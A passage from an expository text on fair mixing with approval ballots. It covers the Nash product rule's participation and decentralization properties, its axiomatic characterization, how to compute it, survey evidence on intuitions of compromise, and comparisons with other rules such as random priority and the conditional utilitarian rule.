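This bound covers groups that average fair share misses. Take the four voters from the previous section, who approve {a}, {a,b}, {b} and {c}. The first three share no approved outcome. If a and b each had weight 1/2, these three would get 1/2, 1 and 1/2, so the bound guarantees them a total of at least $(0.707 + 1 + 0.707)^2/4 \approx 1.46$. The mixture with 7/20 on a, 7/20 on b and 3/10 on c satisfies average fair share but gives them only 1.4. The Nash product rule puts 3/8 on a, 3/8 on b and 1/4 on c, which gives them 1.5.

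### Joining the vote always helps

The Nash product rule also gives individuals a reason to vote, which protecting groups doesn't guarantee. A voter who joins always gains, unless the others' choice would already have satisfied that voter completely. Aziz and colleagues call this strict participation.

It is easy to see that joining never hurts. Suppose Ann's satisfaction probability fell when she joined. The product for the other voters can't have risen, because the mixture chosen without her already maximized it. The old mixture would then have a larger product for all the voters, Ann included, and the rule would have kept it. (If several mixtures tie in Ann's absence, the comparison uses the one that is best for her.)

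Brandl and colleagues prove a stronger result, which shows how much she gains:

$$U_{\text{joining}} \ge U_{\text{absent}} + \frac{1 - U_{\text{absent}}}{n},$$

where $n$ includes Ann. Joining closes at least $1/n$ of the gap between what she would have had and full satisfaction. In the five-voter example, voter 1 would get at most 1/2 by staying home, and gets 3/5 by voting. The bound also gives 1/2 + 1/10 = 3/5, so it can't be improved in general.

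Some voters gain much more than the bound guarantees. Without voter 4, the rule would put 2/3 on d and 1/3 on b, and voter 4 would get nothing. By joining, voter 4 gets 2/5, twice the share that a fifth voter brings. This happens because voter 3, who approves both a and b, now contributes to a instead of b. One voter's participation can also hurt another. Voter 5, who approves both b and d, drops from 1 to 3/5 when voter 4 joins.

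Suppose everyone contributes one euro of their own money. Multiplying the bound by $n$ shows that Ann's euro increases spending on projects she approves by at least one euro. If 40% of the others' money already goes to those projects, strict participation alone guarantees only that spending on them will rise by more than 40 cents. A donor who could give the euro directly to one of these projects would want the full euro's worth. The result also holds for unequal contributions if the rule weights each voter's logarithm by the amount paid in.

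All of this compares voting honestly with not voting. It does not address whether a voter could do even better by reporting a false approval set.

### Separate camps

Suppose nine voters approve only outcome a and one voter approves only outcome b. The rule maximizes $9 \ln z_a + \ln z_b$, which gives 9/10 of the weight to a and 1/10 to b. The egalitarian rule would split the weight equally, and the utilitarian rule would give it all to a.

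Now suppose the nine disagree. Either five want outcome a₁ and four want a₂, or each of the nine has a different favourite. The tenth voter still approves only b. The table shows that voter's satisfaction probability under the three rules, assuming the utilitarian rule divides the weight equally between outcomes tied for the most approvals.

| The other nine voters | Nash product rule | Egalitarian rule | Utilitarian rule |
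|---|---|---|---|
| all approve the same outcome | 1/10 | 1/2 | 0 |
| split five against four | 1/10 | 1/3 | 0 |
| each approve a different outcome | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

Aziz and colleagues call the property in the Nash column "decentralization". It applies when the voters and outcomes divide into camps and nobody approves an outcome from another camp. Each camp then gets total weight in proportion to its number of voters, and the rule divides that weight among the camp's outcomes in the same proportions as it would if the other camps didn't exist.

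The proof relies on the way logarithms separate products. Let camp $k$ have $n_k$ voters and a total weight of $\lambda_k$, and let $V_i$ be what voter $i$ would get if that camp had all the weight. Then $U_i = \lambda_k V_i$, and

$$\sum_i \ln U_i = \sum_k n_k \ln \lambda_k + \sum_k \sum_{i \in \text{camp } k} \ln V_i.$$

The first part depends only on how the camps share the weight, and the second only on what happens inside each camp, so we can maximize them separately. The first part is largest when $\lambda_k = n_k / n$.

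The tenth voter therefore doesn't need to know about the others' disputes, and the nine can't reduce b's share by inventing new options for themselves. The result depends on the camps being completely separate. If one of the nine also approves b, that voter is satisfied either way, so the weight is split 8 to 1 between the eight who approve only a and the one who approves only b. The lone voter's share then rises from 1/10 to 1/9.

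### Beyond approval ballots

The central inequality relies on nonnegative utilities and a convex set of feasible profiles, not on voters only approving or rejecting outcomes. If voters instead give each outcome a nonnegative score and value a mixture by its average score, the feasible set is still convex, and the proof of core fair share works without change.

In their 2026 paper on approximate strategyproofness, Aziz and colleagues extend the inequality and the core property to all concave utilities. A voter's utility is concave if a blend of any two mixtures gives the voter at least the corresponding weighted average of the two mixtures' utilities. This allows for diminishing returns and a taste for variety. For example, a citizen's utility is concave if it equals the smaller of the library's budget and the sports centre's budget.

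A small change to the earlier argument proves the inequality for concave utilities. Shifting a fraction $t$ of the weight now gives voter $i$ at least $U^*_i + t\,(U_i - U^*_i)$, rather than exactly that amount. So $g(t)$ is now a lower bound on the sum of logarithms after the shift. That sum can't exceed its maximum, $g(0)$, so $g$ still can't be rising at $t = 0$, and the rest of the derivation is the same. The argument doesn't require the utility functions to be smooth.

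Concavity rules out thresholds. Suppose two citizens each have a favourite project that is useless unless it gets at least 60% of the budget. At most one project can reach 60%, so the product is zero however the money is divided, and the rule ranks all divisions equally. A lottery that funds one project in full would give each citizen an even chance of getting their favourite.

"Leaving with a share of $s/n$" can mean two things. A group could control the whole decision with probability $s/n$, which multiplies its members' utilities by $s/n$, or it could take $s/n$ of the money and spend it. For approval utilities, the two are equivalent. With diminishing returns, the first part of a budget does more good than the last, so a group with half the money can get more than half the benefit. The core property for concave utilities uses the first meaning, and Kroer and Peters point out that this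 makes it a much weaker guarantee.

They also note that the Nash product rule can fail the second version when projects can use only a limited amount of money. For example, three citizens have €30,000 to divide. The first approves a playground and a choir, the second approves the playground and a theatre, and the third approves only a museum. The playground can use at most €6,000. The rule gives €6,000 each to the playground, the choir and the theatre, and €12,000 to the museum, so each citizen sees €12,000 spent on approved projects. But the first two citizens' share of the budget is €20,000. If they left with it, they could fund the playground fully and spend €7,000 on the choir and €7,000 on the theatre, so each would see €13,000 spent on approved projects.

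The weaker form of the core property still holds. With the whole €30,000, the pair could get €18,000 each, and two thirds of that is €12,000, which is what the rule gives them. The central inequality also holds, since spending limits leave the feasible set convex, but it no longer guarantees a group as much as it could buy with its own money.

The two meanings agree again if multiplying all spending by any number multiplies utility by the same number. *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (2025) proves that, for concave utilities with this property, maximizing the product still produces a Lindahl equilibrium. The citizen who values the smaller of two budgets meets this condition, but citizens whose projects have spending limits do not.

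Outside the approval model, maximizing the product also requires deciding what counts as zero utility. *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to organizations that train one machine-learning model together without sharing their data. It defines each organization's utility as a constant minus the model's prediction error on that organization's data, with the constant slightly above the worst possible error. When the error functions are convex, the utilities are concave, and maximizing their product gives a model in the core.

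The choice of constant matters. Suppose ten organizations used a constant so large that every utility was between 99 and 100. A group of nine would have a reason to leave only if some model could multiply its members' utilities by at least 10/9, and none could. The core would then rule out only inefficient models. Approval ballots avoid this problem because a satisfaction probability of zero has a fixed meaning.

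Harms are harder to handle than benefits. Cookson and colleagues study decisions such as where to put a landfill, where each outcome harms some people more than others. They argue that the usual idea of the core makes no sense here, because a group that leaves and picks its own site also harms people outside the group. They propose two replacements and show that one can be achieved by converting the harms into benefits and then maximizing the product.

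## Why the product and not another formula, and how to compute it

Many formulas favor voters with a low probability of being satisfied. Instead of maximizing the product, a group could maximize the sum of the square roots of the satisfaction probabilities, or minimize the sum of their reciprocals. Both rules also choose efficient mixtures, but they differ from the product in how much weight they give to large groups of voters.

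Suppose ten voters form camps of six, three and one, and each camp approves a single outcome that nobody else approves. Unanimous fair share requires that the camps get at least 60%, 30% and 10%. These shares add up to 100%, so only one mix satisfies the requirement.

| What the rule maximizes | Camp of 6 | Camp of 3 | Camp of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum of $U_i$ (utilitarian) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| sum of $\sqrt{U_i}$ | 78% | 20% | 2% |
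| sum of $\ln U_i$ (Nash product) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| minus the sum of $1/U_i$ | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| the lowest $U_i$ (egalitarian) | 33% | 33% | 33% |

### Only the logarithm gives proportional shares

The first four rules in the table all maximize a sum of the form $\sum_i g(U_i)$, with a different function $g$ each time. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong proved in a 2002 manuscript that the logarithm is the only $g$ for which such a rule satisfies unanimous fair share, as Brandl and colleagues report in *Funding Public Projects*. (Multiplying the logarithm by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the rule.)

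When $g$ has a continuous derivative, three camps are enough to prove it. Let the camps make up fractions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ of the electorate, and let their outcomes get weights $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. The rule maximizes

$$x_1\,g(z_1) + x_2\,g(z_2) + x_3\,g(z_3).$$

At the maximum, shifting a little weight from one camp to another can't increase the sum, so $x_k\,g'(z_k)$ must be the same for all three camps. Unanimous fair share forces $z_k = x_k$. Hence

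$$x_1\,g'(x_1) = x_2\,g'(x_2) = x_3\,g'(x_3)$$

for any three positive fractions that sum to 1.

Let $h(x) = x\,g'(x)$, and take any two fractions $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1. Choose a third fraction $w$ small enough that $x + w$ and $y + w are both below 1$. An electorate with camps of size $x$, $w$ and $1 - x - w$ gives $h(x) = h(w)$, and one with camps of size $y$, $w$ and $1 - y - w$ gives $h(y) = h(w)$. So $h(x) = h(y)$, and $h$ is a constant $c$. Then $g'(x) = c/x$, and $g(x)$ is $c \ln x$ plus a constant. The constant $c$ must be positive, because otherwise proportional shares would not be the unique maximum.

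The argument needs more than two camps. With only two, of sizes $x$ and $1 - x$, it would only show that $h(x) = h(1-x)$, which doesn't force $h$ to be constant. For example, $g(x) = \ln x + x - x^2/2$ gives $h(x) = 1 + x - x^2$, which meets this condition but is not constant. A rule based on this $g$ gives any two rival camps proportional shares. But with camps of two, one and one voters, it gives the pair 51.4% and each single voter only 24.3%, less than the 25% that unanimous fair share requires.

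The theorem covers only rules that maximize a sum. In a sum, voters who are equally satisfied with two mixtures have no effect on which of the two ranks higher. Fairness and efficiency don't require this property, though it seems reasonable. Brandl and colleagues describe an efficient, decomposable rule that lacks it. The rule starts from the Nash product mixture, and each voter then moves their whole share to one approved outcome that already has positive weight. The result is still efficient because efficiency depends only on which outcomes get weight. However, Brandl and colleagues call such rules artificial and know of no other natural formula that does as well.

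### Six axioms instead of a formula

Ani Guerdjikova and Klaus Nehring derived the product without assuming a sum. Their 2014 working paper, *Weighing Experts, Weighing Sources*, is about how much weight to give experts whose areas of competence overlap. Each area corresponds to a voter who approves of the experts competent in it. Brandl and colleagues restate the result in voting terms in a 2023 presentation of *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*. The Nash product rule is the only rule that satisfies all of the following axioms.

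| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Convexity | If two mixtures tie, every blend of them ties too. |
| Continuity | Apart from ties, small changes in the make-up of the electorate don't cause jumps in the result. |
| Reinforcement | If two separate electorates would choose the same mixture, they also choose it when they vote together. |
| Ex post dominance | A dominated outcome gets no weight. |
| Exclusion | Deleting an outcome that gets no weight doesn't change the result. |
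| Proportionality | If every voter approves exactly one outcome, each outcome's weight equals its share of the voters. |

Convexity and continuity are mostly technical, and ex post dominance is hard to fault as long as approval ballots reflect what voters want. The other three can be disputed.

Any rule that maximizes a sum satisfies reinforcement, since a mixture that maximizes the sum in each electorate also maximizes the combined sum. Reinforcement excludes rules that respond to how popular an outcome is. Suppose each voter assigns their share to the approved outcome with the most supporters, as the conditional utilitarian rule requires. In an electorate of six, one voter approves {a,b}, one approves {a} and four approve {c}. The voter who likes both a and b picks a, and the result is 1/3 on a and 2/3 on c. A separate electorate of nine, with three voters for {a}, five for {b,c} and one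 for {c}, chooses the same mixture. When all fifteen vote together, b has six supporters and a has five, so the voter who likes both switches to b and the mixture changes. One could defend the switch, because b now pleases more people than a. The Nash product rule keeps 1/3 on a and 2/3 on c.

Exclusion reflects the view that options nobody uses shouldn't affect anyone's claim. Bogomolnaia and colleagues studied a guarantee based on the opposite view, where a voter's minimum is the fraction of feasible outcomes that the voter approves. If one voter approves a, b and c, and another approves only d, the first is entitled to 3/4. A rule could meet this guarantee by putting 3/4 on a and 1/4 on d. Deleting the unused outcomes b and c would then cut the first voter's entitlement to 1/2. People who think voters deserve a larger share for approving more outcomes have a reason to reject exclusion.

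Proportionality is the most contentious axiom because it assumes from the start that the number of people who want an outcome matters. A supporter of the egalitarian rule would reject it for the club that has to train all its members. Proportionality also separates the product from an ordinary approval vote, since the utilitarian rule satisfies the other five axioms if it treats all mixtures of the most-approved outcomes as tied.

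### Voters who contribute different amounts

Because the Nash product rule spends each voter's share only on approved outcomes, it suits voluntary contributions, which need not be equal. If voter $i$ pays in $C_i$ euros, the rule maximizes

$$\sum_i C_i \ln U_i,$$

so a person who contributes €3 counts as much as three people with the same approval set who contribute €1 each.

In the five-voter example, suppose that everyone except voter 4 contributes €1. Voter 4, who approves a and c, decides how much to add.

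| Voter 4 pays | Spent on a | b | c | d | Total for a and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €0 | €1.33 | €0 | €2.67 | €0 |
| €1 | €2 | €0 | €0 | €3 | €2 |
| €2 | €3 | €0 | €0 | €3 | €3 |
| €3 | €3.50 | €0 | €0.70 | €2.80 | €4.20 |

The first euro also leads voter 3 to move their euro from b to a, as in the previous section. The second euro raises combined spending on a and c by exactly €1. The third raises it by €1.20, because voter 2, who had been funding only d, now gives 20 cents to c.

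The previous section's guarantee, that each extra euro raises spending on the contributor's approved outcomes by at least a euro, rests on a bound that Brandl and colleagues prove. Let $C$ be the total pool and $U$ the fraction of it that goes to outcomes the contributor approves, so that $C\,U$ is the amount spent on them. The difficult part of the proof shows that when the contributor adds money, $U$ rises at a rate of at least $(1-U)/C$ per euro. The amount spent on approved outcomes then rises at a rate of

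$$U + C\,\frac{dU}{dC} \;\ge\; U + (1 - U) = 1.$$

Brandl and colleagues know of no rule other than the Nash product rule that is efficient and gives contributors this guarantee for any number of projects. They think it plausible that no other such rule exists, but have not proved it.

The guarantee is weaker when people like some acceptable projects more than others. Suppose two donors each have €1 and a pet project that the other considers worthless. Each values a euro spent on their own pet project at 1.1 and a euro spent on a compromise project at 1. Each gets 1.1 if both fund their pet projects and 2 if both fund the compromise. An efficient rule therefore has to spend some money on a project that is nobody's favorite. Brandl and colleagues also give a three-donor example in which no efficient rule can always make contributing worth as much to a donor as giving directly to their favorite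 project. This conflict disappears with approval ballots, because all acceptable projects count the same.

### Personal prices

In the Lindahl equilibrium from the previous section, everyone gets the same mixture but faces different prices. Each person's price for an outcome is the fraction of its cost that they pay. In an ordinary market, by contrast, everyone faces the same prices and buys different amounts.

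In the five-voter example with equal contributions, voters 3 and 4 each pay half the cost of a, and voters 1, 2 and 5 each pay a third of the cost of d. Voter 3 has 1/5 of the total budget, which at half price buys a weight of 2/5 on a. Nobody funds b. Voter 3 would pay at most half its cost, since a is just as good and costs half. Voter 5 would pay at most a third, so together they would cover only five sixths. Nobody funds c either, because voters 2 and 4 would also cover only five sixths of its cost.

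Brandon Fain, Ashish Goel and Kamesh Munagala proved in 2016 that if outcomes have no spending limits, a mixture is a Lindahl equilibrium exactly when it maximizes the product. Kroer and Peters include a proof. This gives another reason to use the product, based on what people would buy rather than on a fairness requirement. The organizer can calculate the prices from the ballots, so no real trading takes place.

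### Finding the mixture

Some Nash product mixtures have irrational weights. If four voters approve {a,b}, {a,c}, {b,c} and {c}, the best mixture puts $(7-\sqrt{17})/16$, or about 0.18, on each of a and b, and the remaining 0.64 on c. A computer can still approximate the weights to any desired precision, because every local maximum of the objective is also a global maximum.

A simple method called proportional response works in rounds. It starts with a mixture that gives every outcome some weight. In each round, voters divide their $1/n$ among their approved outcomes in proportion to the current weights, and the contributions add up to the next mixture:

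$$z_x^{\text{new}} = \sum_{i \,:\, x \in A_i} \frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{z_x}{U_i}.$$

In the five-voter example, we start with a weight of 0.25 on each outcome. Voter 1 gives the full 0.2 to d, and each of the others splits 0.2 equally between two outcomes. Outcomes a, b and c each receive two half-shares, for a total of 0.2. Outcome d receives a full share and two half-shares, for a total of 0.4.

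In the next round, voters 2 and 5 see twice as much weight on d as on their other approved outcome, so each gives 0.133 to d and 0.067 to the other. Voters 3 and 4 still divide their shares equally. The weights become 0.2 on a, 0.167 on each of b and c, and 0.467 on d.

| Round | a | b | c | d | Product of the $U_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.0156 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.0230 |
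| 2 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.467 | 0.0252 |
| 10 | 0.342 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.563 | 0.0318 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.0346 |

Thomas Cover published this method in 1984 for choosing an investment portfolio, with stocks in place of outcomes and possible market results in place of voters. He showed that the product approaches its maximum. Brandl and colleagues give a shorter proof for voting, which shows that the product never falls from one round to the next. If only one mixture has the largest product, the weights approach that mixture.

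To decide when to stop, we can look at how fast the weights are still growing. Each round multiplies the weight on outcome $x$ by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \,:\, x \in A_i} \frac{1}{U_i}.$$

This is the sum from the previous section's optimality test, divided by $n$, so no factor exceeds 1 at the optimum. After two rounds of the example, the largest factor is 1.09, for outcome a. Cover's error bound guarantees that the best possible geometric mean of the satisfaction probabilities is at most 9% above the current one (the actual difference is 6.5%). Kroer and Peters prove that the largest factor also limits how unfair the current mixture can be, so in this example no group could leave with its share and multiply every member's satisfaction probability by more than 1.09.

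If we stop after one or more rounds, the mixture is decomposable, because it consists of the voters' own contributions. But b and c both still have some weight, which makes the mixture inefficient in this example. After ten rounds, we could move the 0.047 on each of b and c to a and d, which would help voter 1 and hurt nobody. The resulting mixture, 0.389 on a and 0.611 on d, is efficient, but it leaves voters 3 and 4 slightly short of the 2/5 that group fair share guarantees them. We can make this shortfall as small as we like by running more rounds.

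The method's convergence rate was an open question for almost forty years. Kroer and Peters prove that after $t$ rounds with $m$ outcomes, the average of the logarithms $\ln U_i$ is within $\ln(m)/t$ of its maximum. Renbo Zhao had independently found the same bound in 2023. This is a worst-case bound, and the method often does much better. In the five-voter example, the bound on the gap after ten rounds is 0.139, while the actual gap is 0.016.

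Kroer and Peters get this bound by rewriting the problem so that the unknowns are each voter's contribution to each outcome, instead of only the totals. Proportional response is mirror descent, a standard optimization method, applied to the rewritten problem.

The new method also works when projects have spending limits. In the previous section's playground example, the Nash product rule gave the museum €12,000, although its only supporter had €10,000. Under the new method, the playground's two supporters pay €3,000 each towards it and spend their remaining €7,000 each on the choir and the theatre, and the museum gets €10,000. Fain, Goel and Munagala asked in 2016 whether anyone could compute such an equilibrium efficiently. Kroer and Peters show that standard software can, even for large instances based on real participatory budgeting votes.

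### Whether people prefer the product

The axioms show what someone has to accept to favor the product, but not whether people find its results fair. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested this with US adults in *Intuitions of Compromise*. For each question, participants read about three equally large groups and three health-care proposals, and chose the proposal they thought was the best compromise. The proposals would shorten waiting times or journeys, lengthen lives or reduce costs by different amounts for each group.

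In one scenario, a proposal would save the three groups $1, $101 and $101 per medical visit, and another would save each group $51. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153, while the second has by far the larger product. (A third proposal, which would save them $51, $1 and $1, was worse by both measures.)

Because the numbers were hard to compare, some participants also saw charts. An area chart showed the sum of the gains, and a three-dimensional chart showed their product as a volume. Each version of the survey had 102 participants. They gave 216 answers to questions where the sum and the product favored different proposals, and 132 to control questions where they favored the same one.

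| Chart shown | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Control questions: chose the proposal favored by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

Random guessing would give 33% in every column. Participants clearly preferred the product even when they saw only the area chart, which should have favored the sum. The version without charts is weaker evidence. Only 42% of answers to its control questions matched the proposal with both the largest sum and the largest product, so many participants may have been guessing. Moore and colleagues also found that people preferred the product to maximizing the lowest gain and to a sum with a penalty for inequality.

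The sum and the product usually selected the same proposal. Moore and colleagues drew these questions from 19,657 possible scenarios with gains of 1, 51 or 101, and the two formulas selected different proposals in only 162 of them. When they picked gains at random between 1 and 101, the formulas differed about 17% of the time, and participants again favored the product.

None of these cases was all-or-nothing. Every proposal gave every group a gain of at least 1, and the gains varied in size, so no group simply accepted or rejected a proposal. Participants also had to choose one proposal rather than mix several. The results show that many people prefer balanced gains to a larger total, at least when the fallback is no gain. They give little support to the claim that a group's share should be proportional to its size, because all the groups were the same size.

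## Other ways to choose a mixture

The Nash product rule is efficient and protects groups, but it is not strategyproof, because a voter can sometimes gain by reporting a false approval set. Its results are also hard to check by hand. Several other rules are simpler or strategyproof, but each gives something up in return. The table shows the mixtures they produce in the five-voter example, where the voters approve {d}, {c,d}, {a,b}, {a,c} and {b,d}.

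| Rule | a | b | c | d | Lowest $U_i$ | Sum of the $U_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Egalitarian | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Random priority | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 7/15 | 0.37 | 2.47 |
| Conditional utilitarian | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 3/5 | 0.30 | 2.60 |
| Fair utilitarian | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 | 0.40 | 2.60 |
| Maximum payment | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 | 0.40 | 2.60 |
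| Nash product | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 | 0.40 | 2.60 |

### Serving the majority or the worst-off voter

The utilitarian rule puts all the weight on the outcome with the most approvals, and divides it equally if several outcomes tie. This maximizes the sum of satisfaction probabilities, so the result is always efficient. The rule is also strategyproof, but it offers minorities no protection.

The egalitarian rule maximizes the lowest satisfaction probability. In the example, voter 1 approves only d and voter 3 approves only a and b, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and one of them must have 1/2 or less. Splitting the weight equally between a and d gives all five voters 1/2. In larger problems, a computer finds the highest possible minimum, fixes the probabilities of the voters who can't get more than that, and repeats this for the rest until every voter's probability is fixed. Aziz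 and colleagues note in *Fair mixing* that this requires solving at most $n + 1$ linear programs.

The egalitarian rule gives no protection to groups. It treats 99 identical voters the same as one, so the lone Wednesday member of the club got half the meetings.

### Giving every voter a turn

An old way to prevent lying is to draw one voter at random and let that person decide. If each voter has a single favourite, this gives every outcome a weight proportional to its number of supporters. With approval ballots, the chosen voter may be indifferent between several outcomes, so the method must include a rule for picking among them.

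Random priority puts all the voters in a random order. The first voter narrows the list to the outcomes they approve, the next voter narrows it further, and so on. The rule skips any voter who approves nothing still on the list. Suppose the order in the five-voter example begins with 3, 1 and 5. Voter 3 leaves a and b on the list, voter 1 approves neither and has no effect, and voter 5 narrows the list to b. The rule's mixture is the average over all 120 possible orders. Outcome b wins if voter 3 comes first and voter 5 precedes voter 4 (probability 1/10), or if voter 5 comes first and voter 3 precedes voters 1 and 2 (probability 1/15), so its weight in the mixture is 1/6.

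The conditional utilitarian rule, which Duddy introduced in 2015, uses approval counts instead. Each voter's $1/n$ goes to the outcome they approve of that has the most approvals overall, or is split equally among those outcomes if several tie. In the five-voter example, this gives the same split we used earlier to illustrate decomposability, because a, b and c tie with two approvals each.

Both rules are strategyproof and satisfy group fair share. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, a voter can't gain by lying. Their own share already goes entirely to outcomes they approve. Hiding an approval can only make other people less likely to give their shares to that outcome, and a false approval can only draw other people's shares towards something the voter doesn't want.

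Neither rule is efficient, because each puts weight on both b and c. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, moving the 1/10 on each of them to a and d would raise voter 1 from 0.6 to 0.7. But it would leave only 3/10 on outcomes that voters 3 or 4 approve, and group fair share entitles those two voters to 2/5.

More generally, Brandl and colleagues point out that no decomposable mixture can improve on the conditional utilitarian one for some voters without hurting others. The conditional utilitarian rule sends each voter's share to the most popular outcomes that the voter approves, which produces the largest sum of satisfaction probabilities that any decomposable mixture can have. An improvement would need a larger sum, so only mixtures that break group fair share can provide one.

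### How much they can waste

Random priority is usually more wasteful than the conditional utilitarian rule. For example, six voters might be split into two camps of three. Each camp has an outcome that all its members approve, and each voter also shares one approved outcome with a partner in the other camp. The camp outcomes have three approvals each and the shared outcomes only two, so the conditional utilitarian rule gives each camp's outcome probability 1/2, and everyone has a satisfaction probability of 1/2. Under random priority, the first voter's partner comes before both of that voter's campmates a third of the time. The chosen outcome then satisfies only two people instead of three, which lowers everyone's satisfaction probability to 4/9.

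The conditional utilitarian rule's sum of satisfaction probabilities is never lower than random priority's. Random priority always selects an outcome that the first voter in the random order approves, while the conditional utilitarian rule gives that voter's share to the most popular outcome they approve. Aziz and colleagues prove that whenever random priority is efficient, so is the conditional utilitarian rule. Random priority gives some weight to every undominated outcome, so if it is efficient, every mixture of undominated outcomes is efficient too. The conditional utilitarian rule always chooses such a mixture.

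To compare the worst cases, they ask what fraction of the attainable satisfaction a rule delivers. A fraction of 1/3 means that some other mixture would triple every voter's satisfaction probability. For the conditional utilitarian rule with $n \ge 5$ voters, the fraction is never below

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{3}{n^{1/3}}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n^{1/3}}\right).$$

This is 93% for five voters, 52% for a hundred and 27% for a thousand. For large electorates it shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, and a construction shows that the real worst case shrinks at the same rate.

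The construction with 1,000 voters has 100 "insiders", who all approve outcome a, and 900 "outsiders". Each outsider approves a personal outcome, which ten insiders also approve, so it has 11 approvals. Another 900 outcomes have ten supporters each, all of them outsiders, and each outsider approves ten of these outcomes.

The insiders give their shares to a, which has 100 approvals. Each outsider funds their personal outcome, because it has 11 approvals and the outcome that only outsiders approve has ten. The other ten supporters of each personal outcome are insiders, so no outsider's share helps another outsider. Each outsider gets a 0.1% chance of an outcome they approve, the minimum possible, while each insider gets 19%. If a had two thirds of the weight and the outcomes that only outsiders approve shared the rest equally, each insider would get 67% and each outsider 0.37%, so everyone's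 chances would be at least 3.5 times as high. The rule fails because it counts approvals without considering whether the voters who approve an outcome also benefit from others.

Random priority can do far worse. Suppose 1,000 voters form two camps of 500, each with an outcome that all its members approve, and every possible group of nine voters also has an outcome that only those nine approve. The first nine voters in a random order almost always come from both camps. The only outcome they all approve is then their own, which leaves the other 991 with nothing. Each voter's satisfaction probability is about 1.1%, while a coin toss between the two camps would give everyone 50%, about 46 times as much. With the best choice of group sizes, the fraction that random priority delivers is at most of order $\ln n / n$. (The example needs more than $10^{21}$ outcomes, so nobody will meet it at a club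 meeting. The conditional utilitarian rule's bad case needs only 1,801.)

Random priority's weights are also hard to compute. Twenty voters can be ordered in more than two billion billion ways. Finding the exact weights is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and researchers don't expect a fast general method to exist. When *Fair mixing* appeared, researchers did not know whether a fast method could approximate the weights to within any given percentage. The organizer of a single lottery doesn't need the weights and can draw one order and apply it, but a timetable or a budget requires them. The conditional utilitarian rule only requires counting approvals.

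### Rules that adjust as voters spend

The fair utilitarian rule keeps the idea that each voter spends $1/n$, and removes the waste. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong proposed it in 2002, and Brandl and colleagues later rediscovered it and called it the sequential utilitarian rule. An efficient mixture maximizes a weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities for some choice of importances, and the rule searches for suitable importances while the voters spend their shares:

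1. Every voter starts with an importance of 1. Let $t$ be the highest approval count.
2. Voters who approve an outcome with score $t$ give it their $1/n$, dividing the share equally if they approve several. Their importance is now fixed.
3. The importance of everyone else rises at the same speed until the score of another outcome, counted by importance, reaches $t$. Its supporters who still have their share spend it there, and the process repeats until nobody has anything left.

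In the five-voter example, $t = 3$, and voters 1, 2 and 5 give their shares to d. The importance of voters 3 and 4 then rises. Both approve a, so its score reaches 3 when their importance is 1.5. At that point b and c have scores of 2.5, because each has one supporter whose importance is rising. Voters 3 and 4 therefore give their shares to a. When the process ends, every outcome with positive weight has a score of exactly $t$ and no outcome has a higher score, so the mixture is efficient.

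One advantage of the fair utilitarian rule over the Nash product rule is that it is monotonic, meaning that an outcome's weight never falls when it gains a supporter and nothing else changes. Under the Nash product rule the weight can fall, though the smallest example has nine voters and four outcomes, and Brandl and colleagues have found no large drop. But under the fair utilitarian rule, a voter can sometimes do better by not voting. The smallest known case has 45 voters and five outcomes.

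Its group guarantee is also weaker. Suppose 32 of 99 voters approve outcome x, and each also approves a different personal outcome. Another 65 voters approve outcome y and all 32 personal outcomes, and the last two approve only y. Outcome y has 67 approvals, each personal outcome has 66, and x has 32. After y's supporters have put their shares on y, the importance of the other 32 voters rises. When it reaches 2, every personal outcome has a score of 67 and x has only 64, so all 32 put their shares on their personal outcomes. Each of these voters gets only about 1% on outcomes they approve, though together they could have put 32% on x. The conditional utilitarian rule makes the same choice. Under both rules, the approvals of the 65 voters whose shares go to y still count towards the personal outcomes.

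Under the maximum payment rule, the voters who approve the most popular outcome give their whole shares to it. The rule then repeats this step with the remaining voters until no shares are left, using a fixed order to break ties. In the last example, 67 voters give their shares to y. Outcome x then has 32 remaining supporters and each personal outcome has one, so x gets 32/99. Speroni di Fenizio and Gewurz suggested this method in 2019 for turning approval ballots into votes for parties, and Aziz and colleagues studied it as a way of dividing budgets.

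They prove that the rule always gives a group with a common outcome at least half the average that average fair share requires. Suppose that $s$ voters all approve x and that $r$ of them still have their shares. Outcome x then has at least $r$ possible contributors, so the next outcome the rule picks receives at least $r/n$. Any member of the group who contributes to it is guaranteed at least $r/n$. Summing over the group gives at least $(1 + 2 + \dots + s)/n$, an average of $(s+1)/(2n)$.

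The maximum payment rule is monotonic and simple enough to work out on paper. It also handles combined elections better than the Nash product rule. In an example from the same paper, the Nash product rule gives a sports club 60% of the budget in one district and 61% in another, the largest share in both. When the districts vote together, the club gets only 56%. Under the maximum payment rule, an outcome that comes first in both districts always gets a combined share between its two district shares.

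The price is efficiency. Consider ten voters and the familiar four outcomes:

| Approval set | {d} | {c,d} | {a,b} | {a,c} | {b,d} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

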